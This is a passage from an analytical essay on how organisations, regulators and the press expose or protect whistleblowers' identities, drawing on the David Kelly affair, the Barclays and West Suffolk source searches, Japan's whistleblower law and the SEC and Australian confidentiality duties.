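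Replacing "yes" with "no comment" does not help if press officers still deny the wrong names, because a reporter can keep guessing until they refuse to deny one. Partial denials also narrow the list. If press officers deny only the 12 least plausible of 20 names and refuse to comment on the other 8, the chance that each of those 8 people is the source rises from 1/20 to 1/8.

The general rule can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the reporter's estimate that a name is right before she hears the reply. Let *a* be the chance that a press officer gives this reply to the right name, and *b* the chance that he gives it to a wrong one. Her new estimate is

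*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

When press officers confirm only the right name, a wrong name never gets a "yes", so *b* is 0 and her new estimate is 1, or certainty. When they are equally likely to give the reply to any name, *a* equals *b* and her estimate stays at *p*, so she learns nothing. A reply therefore protects the source only if every name gets it, including absurd ones. It must also be delivered the same way each time, because a press officer who refuses instantly for nineteen names and asks to call back about the twentieth has effectively confirmed the twentieth.

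Giving the same reply to every guessed name can't protect an insider whose published description is already too precise. If only one person fits the details, a reporter does not need the press office to confirm anything.

### The government's reasons

The ministry's main reason for confirming the name was to spare Kelly's colleagues. Teare had considered refusing to confirm or deny any name, but rejected the idea, arguing that it would be unfair to let newspapers mistakenly name other people with similar backgrounds. Tebbit described how journalists had pursued one uninvolved official, tapping on the windows of his house to get his children's attention so that they could speak to him.

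Still, every denial that cleared a colleague also brought reporters closer to Kelly. Hutton also objected to Teare that when half a dozen names are circulating, readers understand that the newspapers are speculating, whereas a confirmed name draws all the attention to one person. Teare answered that the story was so big that anyone named would have suffered. She may have been right about the first day or two. But reporters were hunting for an unnamed official partly because the ministry had just described one, and a shorter statement would have made every individual a less promising target. A ministry that refuses to clear anyone does leave innocent people under suspicion. It should help them directly, for instance by sending a press officer, like the one it had on standby for Kelly, to a house that reporters have surrounded.

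Officials also said that his name was bound to come out, and they had some evidence for this. Kelly's friend had recognised his views, The Times had come close, and Tebbit later learned that people had been discussing Kelly's meetings with Gilligan at parties. The Sunday Times reporter who drove to his house had needed no confirmation. But no journalist suggested Kelly's name on the evening of the statement, and the first confirmation came almost 24 hours later. Teare cited this delay to show that the ministry had not been planting clues. It is better evidence against her colleagues' claim that exposure was inevitable, because The Times was still working through a list of names even with the statement and the extra answers. The statement also set off much of the search, and a Guardian journalist testified that it had whetted his appetite.

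Even if Kelly was certain to be exposed, that would only have been a reason to prepare for it. Hutton suggested to Teare that the ministry could have given Kelly 24 hours' notice before naming him, so that he could leave home first, and she agreed that this had been possible. Alastair Campbell, the prime minister's director of communications, said with hindsight that a clean announcement would have been better than letting the name "dribble out".

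Another reason was openness with Parliament. The Foreign Affairs Committee had published its report on 7 July without knowing that a possible source had come forward, and it recommended an investigation of Gilligan's contacts. Ministers feared being accused of a cover-up. Sir David Omand, who coordinated security and intelligence at the Cabinet Office, argued that it would be improper to tell the Intelligence and Security Committee but not the Foreign Affairs Committee, and that telling the latter amounted to telling the public. This is a serious argument for disclosing that someone had come forward, but it does not explain why the Financial Times needed to know who he was. The ministry's statement included a narrower solution, which was to give the name in confidence to the chair of the Intelligence and Security Committee.

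Hoon's special adviser, Richard Taylor, gave a simpler explanation. Press officers could not say "no" if a reporter offered the right name, because that would be a lie. But they could have declined to answer without lying, as they would have done under the draft of 4 July.

The government also stood to gain from identifying Kelly. If he was the source and denied making the allegations, his account would undermine the BBC's story. Tebbit testified that correcting the record would have required a named individual, since nobody would have believed an anonymous one. The government was therefore deciding how well to protect a man whose exposure might help it in a public dispute. But Campbell and Tebbit both knew that Kelly might also say awkward things about the dossier. *The Independent*'s "Lord Hutton questions decision to name Kelly" reports that the judge asked why his name had to come out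 at all, given that two committees of MPs had already cleared ministers and the BBC had withdrawn its most serious charge.

### What Lord Hutton concluded

The lawyer for Kelly's family argued that the government had a deliberate strategy to leak the name without appearing to do so, citing the statement, the approved answers, the spokesman's briefings and other leaks. Hoon and other witnesses denied it. Hoon acknowledged that he had known on 9 July that press officers would confirm a correct guess, and BreakingNews.ie reported this as an admission that he had approved the plan. There was also evidence that Campbell had wanted to go further, as The Independent's *Phase One of the Hutton Inquiry* reported that he had suggested leaking to a newspaper that an official had come forward. Scoop reported testimony that two spokesmen had told Campbell it was a bad idea to leak Kelly's name, so the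 accounts differ on what he proposed.

Witnesses also disagreed about what Kelly had been led to expect. The Independent reported Hatfield's evidence that he and Kelly had both assumed the name would come out quickly, and Janice Kelly's evidence that officials had assured her husband they would not name him. According to Hatfield's own note, which partly fits both accounts, the advice was that naming Kelly was unnecessary at first but likely in the end. A person could reasonably hear that as a promise that the ministry itself would stay silent.

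Hutton considered whether the government had revealed Kelly's name in a "dishonourable or underhand or duplicitous" way, and whether it had failed to take proper steps to help and protect him. The Scientist's *Hutton report blames BBC* described the government as "mostly blameless in the dispute" and a central BBC charge as "unfounded". Hutton also found that nobody was at fault for failing to foresee that Kelly might take his own life. Tony Blair told the House of Commons that the government accepted the report in full (Hansard, 2004).

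Critics thought the report was far too kind to ministers. The London Review of Books wrote that the report had at first seemed to vindicate all of the government's conduct, and that its partisanship became clear once commentators had read it. Some evidence on the second question was uncomfortable for the government. Notes of a meeting on 8 July show officials asking whether the government would be *criticised* for putting Kelly under "wider pressure" if his name became public. Tebbit told the inquiry he had heard that Kelly was coping well, but a Foreign Office memo quoted by The Independent described Kelly as feeling the pressure and not handling it well.

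The first of Hutton's two questions is less useful for designing an identity rule, because it is about motive. Tebbit testified that the approved answers "were not intended to be clues". Even if he was right and everyone involved acted honourably, reporters would have received the same answers and reached the same name. A rule that forbids only deliberate or underhand exposure would not have protected Kelly.

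### Rules for a press office

Press officers should neither confirm nor deny any name, give the same refusal to questions about the person's rank, career or whereabouts, and add that nobody can infer anything from the refusal. This rule would have stopped journalists from confirming Kelly's name by guessing. An organisation needs to adopt it before it has a source to protect, because staff who invent a policy under pressure are likely to make exceptions for names that seem unfair or ridiculous.

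The rule must apply to everyone who speaks for the organisation. Hoon acknowledged that his special adviser had also confirmed Kelly's name to journalists, and the prime minister's spokesman briefed from a different office. A single denial from either of them would have narrowed the list, even if the ministry's press officers were disciplined. Colleagues can also undo the protection, because if nineteen of twenty candidates tell reporters that it wasn't them, the one who stays silent is exposed. An employer can't reasonably forbid people to defend themselves, but it can explain this consequence and ask them to give the same refusal.

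Before publishing anything, the organisation should count how many people would fit the combined details in its statement, its prepared answers and existing press coverage. The insider should see all the prepared answers as well as the statement, and have more than half an hour to object. Kelly approved a text that was only part of what the ministry was prepared to say about him.

Some disclosures will still be necessary. If a legislature or regulator needs the name, the organisation can give it privately to a person who has agreed to keep it confidential, but should not treat that as permission to tell the press. It should also not ask a news organisation to confirm or deny a suspect, as Hoon did. That request seeks the same confirmation that the press office should refuse to give, and it puts pressure on reporters' duty to protect their sources. If the organisation concludes that it must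 name someone publicly, it should do so openly, after telling the person when it will happen and making sure they have somewhere to stay. Under the intermediate draft, Kelly's employer would at least have telephoned him before confirming his name.

Journalists can apply the same discipline to each other's sources. Gilligan protected his own source's identity, at least formally, but revealed a colleague's in the same email. A newsroom that promises confidentiality should hold every reporter who learns or guesses the name to that promise, including in private messages to politicians.

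## When an organisation searches for the source

A *source search* is an organisation's effort to find out which insider made a disclosure. It may involve access logs, interviews, postage records or handwriting. An employer that wants a name has to search for it when nobody comes forward. David Kelly did come forward, writing to his manager to admit that he had met a reporter.

### Why employers search

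An employer that wants to check whether a claim is true seldom needs to know who made it. If an anonymous letter alleges that a doctor injected himself with drugs while in charge of a patient, managers can start by questioning the staff who were in the operating theatre, although the letter's writer might be able to tell them more.

An employer may also search for a source to stop a real loss of confidential data, such as medical records or the weights of a trained AI model. Identifying the person matters more in these cases, because someone who has copied such files once can do it again.

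Managers may want to find the critic so that they can discipline her, discredit her or stop her from writing again. They rarely give this as their reason, and may not recognise it as theirs. One test is whether the employer would have searched as hard if the same information had got out without any criticism attached. Another is whom the employer suspects. An employer investigating stolen data would normally begin with people who opened the data without a reason, and should have little interest in who had complained at meetings.

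### Barclays and the anonymous letters

In June 2016 a board member of the British bank Barclays received a letter signed "John Q. Public", whose author claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. It criticised the bank's recruitment of an employee and how its chief executive, James Staley, had dealt with concerns about the same man at a previous employer. Three days later the bank's New York office received a letter with similar complaints, apparently from a group of employees. *Final Notice* (2018), published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of two UK regulators that supervise the bank, records what Staley did about the letters.

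Staley thought the letters were malicious and might be part of a campaign against the employee and the bank. He did not try to identify who wrote the second letter, because the bank's whistleblowing policy protected employees. But on 28 June he asked the security department to find out who had written the first, although he thought the same people had probably sent both. The FCA pointed out that identifying one author could therefore have revealed the other.

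The next day senior colleagues advised him to stop, and he did. On 8 July the compliance department told him that the complaints about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, but did not ask whether he was right. On 11 July he told the security department that he had clearance to go on. Staff sent the envelope to the United States, where a Barclays employee's contacts worked out when and where the postage was bought and what it cost. The security department then tried to get video footage of the purchase but failed, and the search ended in early August without identifying the sender.

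The FCA fined Staley £321,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined him another £321,230 in its own *Final Notice* (2018). Both regulators punished him for trying to identify an author, although the attempt exposed nobody. A ban on retaliation would probably not have covered his conduct, since no author had suffered retaliation.

The FCA found that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, largely because he was a subject of the complaint and a key witness. The regulators did not hold that a source search is always wrong. According to the FCA's announcement, the bank's policy then applied only to employees. Rules protecting "any person" who raised a concern came into force on 7 September, a month after the search ended.

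The bank's policy let staff identify an anonymous whistleblower only after its whistleblowing team had found the allegations false and malicious. Staley had reached that judgement when he first read the letter, even though he believed some of the older allegations about the employee were correct. When the team finished its work in September, it found the complaints unsubstantiated. That is a weaker finding than false and malicious, so it would not have justified a search under the policy either.

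The Barclays board did not hear about the search until early 2017. An insider usually cannot complain about a search because she does not know it is happening. According to the Bank of England, the regulators therefore required Barclays to tell them every year, until the end of 2020, about any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

### West Suffolk Hospital and the fingerprints

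In October 2018 a man whose wife had died at West Suffolk Hospital in England received an anonymous letter signed "Operating Theatre Staff". The letter claimed that the anaesthetist responsible for a mistake in her care had earlier injected himself with drugs while in charge of another patient, and that the hospital had hushed it up. He took the letter to the police, who decided not to open a criminal investigation. The trust that runs the hospital learned of the letter in December.

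*West Suffolk Review* (Outram, 2021), an independent review for the National Health Service (NHS), found that the letter was partly right. The anaesthetist had given himself two drugs intravenously during an operation to treat back pain, and managers had left him on normal duties against the advice of senior colleagues. But it also found that he was not to blame for the mistake in the care of the woman who died.

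The trust's executives believed that both incidents were closed and that the letter was malicious, so they asked only who had sent it, not why a member of staff had written to a grieving man instead of to them. The trust had kept its inquiry into the anaesthetist confidential, and Outram thought it more likely that the writer knew nothing about it and sincerely believed in a cover-up.

The executives did have a proper reason to start, because the sender knew the widower's address, which might have come from confidential records. Outram accepts that the trust had to investigate a possible data breach. An audit of the electronic records found 201 people who had opened the page showing the address. Somebody reduced the list to 131 by criteria that nobody could later explain, and the trust wrote to all of them. Nearly everyone had a clinical reason for opening the page. The audit was never likely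 to identify the sender, because the address also appeared on paper labels around the hospital and some computers in the operating theatres had a shared login.

An investigation of a data breach could have ended there, but two executives reduced the 131 names to seven, partly by choosing people who they believed knew that the anaesthetist had injected himself. Most of the theatre staff had heard something about it, so this criterion tended to pick out those who had spoken up. Five of the seven were consultant anaesthetists with legitimate reasons to open the record, and four of those had raised concerns about their colleague. On the day the letter was postmarked in Peterborough, one of the suspects had been abroad and another had been in bed after surgery, but nobody told the investigator this before he interviewed them.

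The trust asked the suspects for fingerprints and handwriting. Only one gave fingerprints, which did not match. The trust sent the others a letter warning that refusing without an adequate explanation could be evidence against them. Outram could find no earlier case of an NHS body seeking fingerprints when no crime was suspected.

The handwriting evidence shows how a search can settle on a person too early. In January 2019, before the audit had finished, an executive sent an expert a single comparison sample, an envelope that had held a petition. The petition was started by a consultant whom Outram calls Dr C, a persistent critic of how managers had treated the anaesthetist's case. The executive then proposed sending more of Dr C's handwriting and nobody else's, until a colleague warned that this would look like singling her out. Months later the expert compared samples from five people and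 concluded that Dr C had more likely than not addressed the envelope, the fourth of five levels on his scale of certainty.

Nobody had told him that the earlier list contained 131 people. Suppose that the real writer's sample is certain to look this similar to the envelope, and that one innocent person in twenty would match it equally well. If all 131 people are equally likely candidates, the chance that a person who matches is the writer is 1 / (1 + 130/20), or about 13 percent. With five equally likely candidates, it is 1 / (1 + 4/20), or about 83 percent. The one in twenty is an invented figure, but the example shows how much of the apparent strength of such evidence can come from the shortlist. If the real writer was never on the shortlist, anyone who matches is innocent.

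The trust added the letter to a disciplinary case already open against Dr C. She hired a second expert, who concluded without qualification that she had not written on the envelope, and Outram did not believe she was the author either. Dr C had taken her complaints openly to the trust's chair and then to two other board members, who were already listening to her when somebody posted the letter. She may have needed anonymity less than colleagues who had never dared to speak. The trust dropped the case about 20 months after it began.

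At West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust, most of the board's non-executive directors, whose job was to challenge the executives, learned about the fingerprinting from the press in December 2019. The trust later apologised to the staff and families affected.

### Hyogo and the accused governor

A former head of a regional bureau in Hyogo, a prefecture in western Japan, wrote a document dated 12 March 2024 that accused the prefecture's elected governor, Motohiko Saito, of illegal acts. A special committee of the Hyogo assembly reproduced the document in its 2024 papers. The committee's *Investigation Report* (2025) examined seven allegations, including bullying, improper gifts and kickbacks from credit unions connected with a baseball victory parade. According to its January 2025 papers, the committee also heard a witness about an investigation by the prefecture's personnel section.

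The assembly passed a unanimous vote of no confidence in September 2024, and Saito lost office and stood for election again. His treatment of the document's author also became a legal dispute. Otomo (2025), in *The Mountain Rumbled, and Not One Mouse?*, an article in a university law journal, rejects the widespread view that Saito acted illegally and argues that the assembly disregarded the law. For designing a rule, the chain of command matters more than who is right in that dispute. The personnel section was part of an administration led by the man the document accused, so its staff could hardly be neutral about who had written it.

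The author also lost his privacy when, according to Otomo, details of his conduct later came out online. Hyogo Prefecture writes in *Decision Not to Prosecute over an Alleged Leak of Prefectural Information* (2026) that it appointed a third-party committee in January 2025, after information that seemed to come from its files appeared in online videos and news reports. The committee concluded that the online material was probably the prefecture's. The prefecture filed a criminal complaint against an unknown person, and the police referred an employee to prosecutors, who dropped the case in March 2026 for lack of evidence that the employee had learned the information through work.

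Investigators who search an official's computer for proof of a disclosure are likely to find unrelated private material. Anyone with access to the investigators' files can then use that material against the official. Even a justified search creates this danger, which is a reason to collect little and delete it early.

The third-party committee's procedure is a good model for other leak investigations. It first had to check whether the online material matched the prefecture's files and whether Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act protected whoever had taken it out. It was to trace the leak only if the material matched and the Act did not apply. West Suffolk's executives did not ask the equivalent question before they started trying to identify the source.

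### Japan's ban on searches

In June 2025, Japan's parliament amended the Whistleblower Protection Act to forbid employers from searching for a whistleblower without good reason or from obstructing reports. The changes take effect on 1 December 2026, according to the Consumer Affairs Agency's *On the Revision of the Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The Act already imposed a duty of secrecy, backed by criminal penalties, on staff appointed to handle reports. A ban on searches can also apply to a chief executive or security department that never received the report.

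The agency's *Outline of the Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) and *The 2025 Amendment and Practical Responses* (2025), a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describe the main penalties and presumptions.

| What the employer does | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Dismisses or disciplines a worker because of a protected report | Individuals face up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥300,000, and the organisation a fine of up to ¥30 million |
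| Dismisses or disciplines a worker within a year of her report | The law presumes that the report was the reason, and the employer must prove otherwise |
| Defies an order to appoint staff to handle reports | A fine of up to ¥300,000 |
| Refuses an inspection or gives the agency false information | A fine of up to ¥300,000 |

The agency ties the heaviest penalties to dismissal and discipline and lists the ban on searches separately. An employer that traces an insider and gives her dull work appears to risk much less than one that dismisses her, although the Act also forbids other unfavourable treatment. The presumption lasts only a year, so an employer could also wait for it to expire before retaliating.

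The Act's definition of a protected report leaves a larger gap. The report must concern conduct that is punishable by a criminal penalty or an administrative fine under one of about 500 listed laws. An insider who warns about a lawful danger is therefore not protected, and the Act would not stop her employer from searching for her. An insider who goes to the press needs sufficient grounds to believe her claim and a further reason for going outside the organisation, such as the prospect of retaliation for an internal report.

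The Act also makes it harder for people with little evidence to stay anonymous. It protects an insider who reports to a government agency if she has sufficient grounds, for instance because she saw the misconduct or has proof of it. If she only suspects wrongdoing, she must report it in writing and give the agency her name to be protected.

The most awkward condition is that the insider must not act for an improper purpose. An employer can argue that it has to find the author to learn her motive, and that it needs to know her motive to tell whether it may look for her. Staley and the West Suffolk executives were convinced that the letters were malicious before they knew who had written them. A ban on searching that lets managers decide what counts as a good reason would not have restrained them until a court or regulator disagreed.

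An organisation should treat a disclosure as protected until someone independent finds that it is not. The whistleblowing team at Barclays already worked roughly this way. It handled letters from apparent outsiders like letters from employees, partly because it could not tell whether an employee had written an anonymous letter.

Hyogo prefecture's written rules, set out in its whistleblowing committee's papers (2026), go further than banning searches for the source. The prefecture must prevent such searches whether an insider reports internally, to a government agency or to the media. In all three cases, the people who handle the report must be independent of the head of the organisation and free of conflicts of interest, and outside experts will monitor how they handle it.

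### When an employer has good reason to investigate

Employers have legitimate reasons to investigate leaks. A hospital that ignores a possible theft of medical records fails its patients, and an AI company that loses the files of a dangerous model may put many people at risk. An employer also has some duty to protect staff from false accusations, which Staley believed his colleague faced. Sometimes it needs to protect a whistleblower. If someone in the personnel department leaks her name, the employer cannot stop the leak without searching for its source.

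Bad reports also take up staff time. The lawyer Endo says in the lecture *Issues Left Open by the Amended Act* (2026) that reports in Japan have been increasing and that many of the staff who handle them are worn out. He regards abusive reports as a problem the amendment leaves unsolved. A rule that protected every anonymous accusation unconditionally would let people with a grudge safely harass colleagues.

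Employers also have to decide quickly and with few facts. In an opinion for the Hyogo assembly's committee, the law professor Nomura gave a fair warning against judging the governor with hindsight and against confusing an unwise act with an illegal one. He argued that the law leaves an organisation some choice in how it acts.

But it does not excuse much at Barclays or West Suffolk, because people there objected at the time. Senior colleagues told Staley on the second day that he should not try to identify the authors. Doctors at West Suffolk told executives during the search that demanding fingerprints was a mistake. Neither search identified an author. Outram called the hospital's attempt disproportionate and its failure predictable. An employer that wants to discourage abusive reports would do better to investigate the allegations promptly and publish a correction when they are false,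 which usually doesn't require knowing who made them.

### A test for a legitimate search

A legitimate search needs approval from somebody who does not answer to the managers involved and can refuse it. In a company this could be a committee of outside directors with its own lawyer, and in a public body an inspector from another authority. Hiring an outside investigator is not enough. West Suffolk did so for Dr C's disciplinary case, but he interviewed 25 witnesses proposed by the trust and only six of the 19 she proposed. He then found reasonable support for the belief that she had sent the letter, partly because she had kept raising her concerns. Whoever approves a search should also choose its scope and witnesses.

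The request should state in writing the specific loss or offence that the search is meant to investigate. "To establish who opened this patient's record without a reason" is an acceptable purpose. The test exists to prevent searches that aim "to identify the author of the letter". Whoever approves the search should first ask whether the disclosure might be protected, as the Hyogo committee had to, and whether the employer has investigated what the letter alleges. The stated purpose also determines when the search must end. At West Suffolk, the search would have ended in March 2019, when the audit failed to show that anyone had opened the record improperly.

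Nobody accused in the disclosure should start the search, direct it or receive reports from it. This rule alone would have stopped Staley. It should also cover managers who handled the original complaint, since an anonymous letter about a cover-up is an accusation against them too. A small organisation may have nobody left to run the search, and then an outsider has to. Under Nara Prefecture's *An External Contact Point for Reports by Prefectural Staff* (2025), a report that implicates the governor, the deputy governor or the heads of general affairs or personnel goes straight to an outside lawyer for investigation. Nara's rule is about investigating the claim, but the reason for it applies at least as strongly to searching for the person who made it.

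Investigators should collect only the data that the stated purpose requires, starting with the least intrusive. For a suspected theft of files, this means the access records for those files, not every employee's messages to journalists or a list of people who had objected to a decision. Past dissent should never be a criterion for suspicion, because that would make every critic a suspect. If investigators ask for something as personal as fingerprints, a refusal must not count as evidence. They should also calculate in advance how many innocent people would fit the evidence, and tell any expert the size of the full candidate pool.

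An information barrier should separate investigators from managers. Managers usually need to know how information got out and whether the gap is closed, and investigators can tell them that without naming anyone. Investigators should release a name only if the independent authority finds serious misconduct apart from the disclosure itself. They should also withhold the names of cleared suspects, since a manager could use a list of people who knew about a scandal to decide whom to distrust. Barclays had no such barrier, and Staley received the postage details on the day they arrived from the United States. Hiroshima Prefecture decided in *Revising the Operation of the Whistleblowing System* to separate the office that handles reports from the one that disciplines staff, after finding that combining them had contributed to a wrong conclusion in an earlier case.

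Meeting these conditions takes time, and an employer may have only hours to stop a continuing theft. In that time it can close accounts, change passwords and preserve logs without working out who complained to a regulator. If it must suspend somebody's access immediately, the independent authority can review the decision within a few days.

The conditions are also hard to enforce while a search stays secret. A yearly report to a regulator, like the one Barclays had to make, would expose some abuses if it covered failed searches and people wrongly suspected. Employers should keep records of the approval, the stated purpose and the criteria for each shortlist, so that a court or regulator can check them afterwards. The same records would help anyone judging OpenAI's 2026 investigation.

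The hardest cases involve someone who has both reported a safety concern and committed separate misconduct. An engineer might copy thousands of confidential files to sell to a competitor and also send a regulator a memo about a skipped safety test. The employer may investigate and punish the theft, but it should not use that investigation to find out what she told the regulator, or punish her more severely because of the memo. If she copied only the memo, the supposed loss of secrets is the disclosure itself, and an employer that investigates it as theft is still searching for the source.

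## Confidentiality duties of regulators and other official recipients

An insider who reports to a regulator usually has to trust its staff with her name. They will want to question her, check her documents and put her claims to the company, and each of these steps can reveal who she is. Many laws forbid officials to disclose an insider's identity, but these duties vary widely. The United States has no uniform federal law on this, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. An American insider's protection therefore depends on which agency she approaches.

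### Three statutes compared

In 2010, Congress imposed an important confidentiality duty on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, by adding section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act (GovInfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). Australia's equivalent for companies, section 1317AAE of the Corporations Act, comes from the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Enhancing Whistleblower Protections) Act 2019* (2019). The table compares both provisions with Article 16 of the European Union's whistleblower directive.

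| | EU, Article 16 | US, section 21F(h)(2) | Australia, section 1317AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the secret | Organisations and authorities that handle reports | The SEC, its staff and most of the agencies it shares the information with | Anyone who obtained the information because of the disclosure |
| Which clues count | Any from which somebody may deduce the identity "directly or indirectly" | Any that "could reasonably be expected to reveal" it | Any that are "likely to lead to the identification" of the insider |
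| Main exceptions | A necessary and proportionate legal obligation in an official investigation or a court case | Disclosure to a defendant in a public proceeding, criminal investigations, and sharing with other authorities | Disclosure to listed authorities or a lawyer, and clues (but not the name) that an investigation needs |
| Cost of a breach | Penalties that each member state sets | None stated in the section | Prison, fines and civil penalties |

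These duties protect only insiders whose reports are covered by the law. Section 21F covers information about violations of securities law. The researcher whose employer skipped a safety test would qualify only if the company had violated securities law, for example by misleading investors about its testing.

Australian law suits a safety dissenter much better. Its protected subjects include conduct that "represents a danger to the public or the financial system", which is listed separately from crimes and other breaches of law. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces the Act, explains in *Information Sheet 247* that an "improper state of affairs", another protected subject, need not involve anything unlawful. The insider's motives are also irrelevant, so an employer cannot argue, as it might in Japan, that it must identify her to learn why she wrote. She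 does need reasonable grounds for her suspicion.

### People outside the duty

The SEC can keep an insider's name secret but may be unable to stop someone else from revealing it. Fortune (2014) described a man who had received an SEC award for a tip and whose business partner exposed him in a Chicago lawsuit. Section 21F did not forbid this, because it binds the SEC and the authorities with which it shares information, not the insider's partners or colleagues.

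The Australian section might have covered the partner, since it applies to anyone who learned the insider's identity "directly or indirectly because of" her disclosure. In the invented case of the researcher, a colleague who remembers her objecting at a meeting and tells others that she must be the source probably falls outside the section, because he is repeating something he learned at the meeting. A manager who read her report and repeated the same fact would be covered.

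The complaint that led to President Donald Trump's first impeachment shows that a confidentiality duty offers limited protection when it doesn't bind everyone who might reveal a name. In August 2019 an American intelligence official complained to the inspector general of the intelligence community, an internal watchdog, about a telephone call between Trump and Ukraine's president. The inspector general had to keep the official's name confidential, but politicians and journalists did not.

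In late September a committee of the House of Representatives published the complaint with few redactions. Readers learned that its author had not witnessed most of the events and had heard about them from more than half a dozen officials. The New York Times then reported that the author was a CIA officer who had been posted to the White House. Its executive editor said that readers needed such details to judge whether the complaint was credible. But few CIA officers have worked at the White House, and the people there who knew them were best placed to identify the author from that description.

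Supporters of the president circulated the alleged whistleblower's name. During the impeachment trial in January 2020, Chief Justice John Roberts refused to read out a senator's question that contained it, and the senator then read the question to reporters himself.

An American law that bound everyone, as Australia's does, would be hard to apply to the people who did most of the damage here, because the Constitution protects the press and gives members of Congress immunity for what they say in debate. A narrower rule could still have helped, in which anyone who officially receives a complaint from an inspector general inherits the duty of confidentiality, as most agencies do when they receive information from the SEC. A committee could also remove the passages that describe the author's job and how the author learned the information before it publishes a complaint. The public needed to read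 what the president had said on the telephone, and could have done so without learning where the complainant had worked.

### The notebook in the Pipeline case

All three statutes cover indirect clues, but they set different thresholds. In the earlier example, a regulator's remark that the source had objected at a meeting left four candidates. The European wording requires only that somebody "may" deduce the identity from the information, whereas under the Australian wording the regulator could argue that a one-in-four chance does not make identification "likely". None of the three provisions specifies how much the person receiving the clue is assumed to know already.

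Peter Earle had been a trader at an affiliate of Pipeline Trading Systems, an American company that ran share-trading platforms. He gave the SEC his handwritten notes in early 2010, according to Orrick's *And the Whistle Blows…*. During the investigation, an SEC lawyer showed one of Earle's notebooks to his former supervisor, Gordon Henderson. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2012 that the executive who saw the notebook recognised the handwriting and told colleagues, "Pete's the whistleblower." Compliance Week reported both the newspaper's account and the SEC's denial.

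Brown's *The SEC and Whitleblowers* reprints a letter of reply from George Canellos, who ran the SEC's New York office. He wrote that the lawyer had shown the notebook deliberately, after discussing it with a supervisor. Several witnesses had already volunteered that Earle had gone to the SEC, and Earle had acknowledged that executives knew. The SEC had nevertheless refused to confirm his identity. It had also obtained the notes of about six traders and used other traders' notes in the same interview, so in Canellos's view Earle's notebook did not show that he was cooperating.

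The two sides also disagreed about the order of events. *Sen. Grassley Seeks SEC Assurance on the Protection of Sensitive Whistleblower Information* (Hamilton, 2012) summarises a letter in which Senator Charles Grassley told the SEC's chair that Earle lost his job after the SEC exposed him and then struggled to find work in the industry. Canellos wrote that Earle approached the SEC only after being dismissed. If Canellos was right, the notebook cannot have led to his dismissal, though the exposure could still have made it harder for him to find another job.

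Using several traders' notes was a sensible precaution, but its success depended on where the executive thought the notes came from. Recognizing the handwriting in a notebook would not by itself tell him who gave it to the SEC. If Henderson saw notebooks from all six traders and thought the SEC had obtained them in the same way, each trader would still have a one-in-six chance of being the source. But a company usually knows which documents it has handed over. If it had supplied five notebooks and the SEC produced a sixth, it would know that the sixth came from somewhere else, and the author of that notebook would be the obvious suspect. Orrick noted that it was unclear whether the company had also given the SEC Earle's notes.

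Section 21F did not exist when Earle handed over his notes, so its duty probably did not cover him. The section lets the SEC give identifying information to a defendant when a public proceeding requires it, but an interview during an investigation comes before any such proceeding. Even if the duty had applied, SEC staff would still have had to decide whether the notebook "could reasonably be expected" to reveal the source. Grassley asked whether the SEC counted handwriting as identifying information, covered it in training, and could discipline an employee who showed a source's handwriting to the target of an investigation.

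Regulators should treat handwriting as identifying whenever the person who will see it might recognise it. To avoid exposing the insider, they can type out the relevant passages or first require the company to produce its own copies. If investigators need the original, perhaps because a witness disputes its contents, they should ask the insider before using it. Canellos mentioned a supervisor's approval but not Earle's consent.

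### Investigating without pointing to the source

Investigators usually have to reveal something about an allegation to find out whether it is true. The Australian section lets them disclose clues to an insider's identity without her consent if the clues do not include her name, disclosing them is reasonably necessary for the investigation, and the investigators take all reasonable steps to reduce the risk that someone identifies her. In a criminal trial, a defendant who relies on this exception has to point to evidence that it applies.

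ASIC's guidance for companies describes what reasonable steps might be. Before anyone else reads the insider's report, investigators can *de-identify* it by removing her name, job title, team and anything else that would let a reader work out who made it. They can also look into a concern without mentioning that anybody raised it.

In the invented case, de-identification alone would do little to protect the researcher. If a regulator asks the company why it skipped a particular test, the company can narrow the source to the six people who worked on it, even though the question contains no name or job title. The regulator could instead ask for the plans and results of every safety test on the company's last four models. The answer would reveal the missing test, and hundreds of employees could have prompted the request. This approach takes longer and burdens a company that may have done nothing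 wrong. If the model is about to be released, the regulator may not have time for it and may have to ask directly, in which case it should tell the researcher first.

The duty also affects how managers pass reports to each other. According to ASIC, a manager who receives a disclosure needs the insider's consent to refer it to the company's own whistleblowing office if the referral would identify the insider. A manager who forwards her email there with good intentions could therefore break the law. Consent matters even though the office exists to receive such reports, because the insider may have chosen that manager out of distrust for someone in the office. The manager can usually just ask her.

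Mentioning a report does not always breach the duty. The law firm HSF Kramer summarises two Australian judgments from February 2025, the first to examine the amended protections in detail. Telling someone that a report exists does not necessarily identify its author, so a court has to look at the facts of each case. This is sensible, because a remark that means little to a new employee can reveal the author to a manager who has heard only one person complain about testing.

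### Reporting through a lawyer

An insider who does not trust the SEC with her name can report anonymously through a lawyer. The SEC rule reproduced by FindLaw requires the lawyer to represent her both when she submits the information and when she claims an award, and to give the SEC his own name and contact details. Officials can question her through the lawyer without learning who she is.

An insider who reports anonymously to the SEC can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million, but the SEC must verify her identity before it pays. From then on, she relies on the SEC to keep her identity confidential. The main enforcement action is over by that stage, so the SEC's staff do not know who she is during the period when they would be questioning her colleagues.

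The SEC also tries to conceal whistleblowers' identities when it announces awards. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reports that an order of April 2026 named neither the whistleblower nor the company and contained many redactions. Omitting the company's name provides most of the protection. An employer that knew its own case had produced the award could start looking for the whistleblower in its list of staff, but the redacted order could apply to thousands of companies. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the SEC rewarded the right person or treated similar tips alike.

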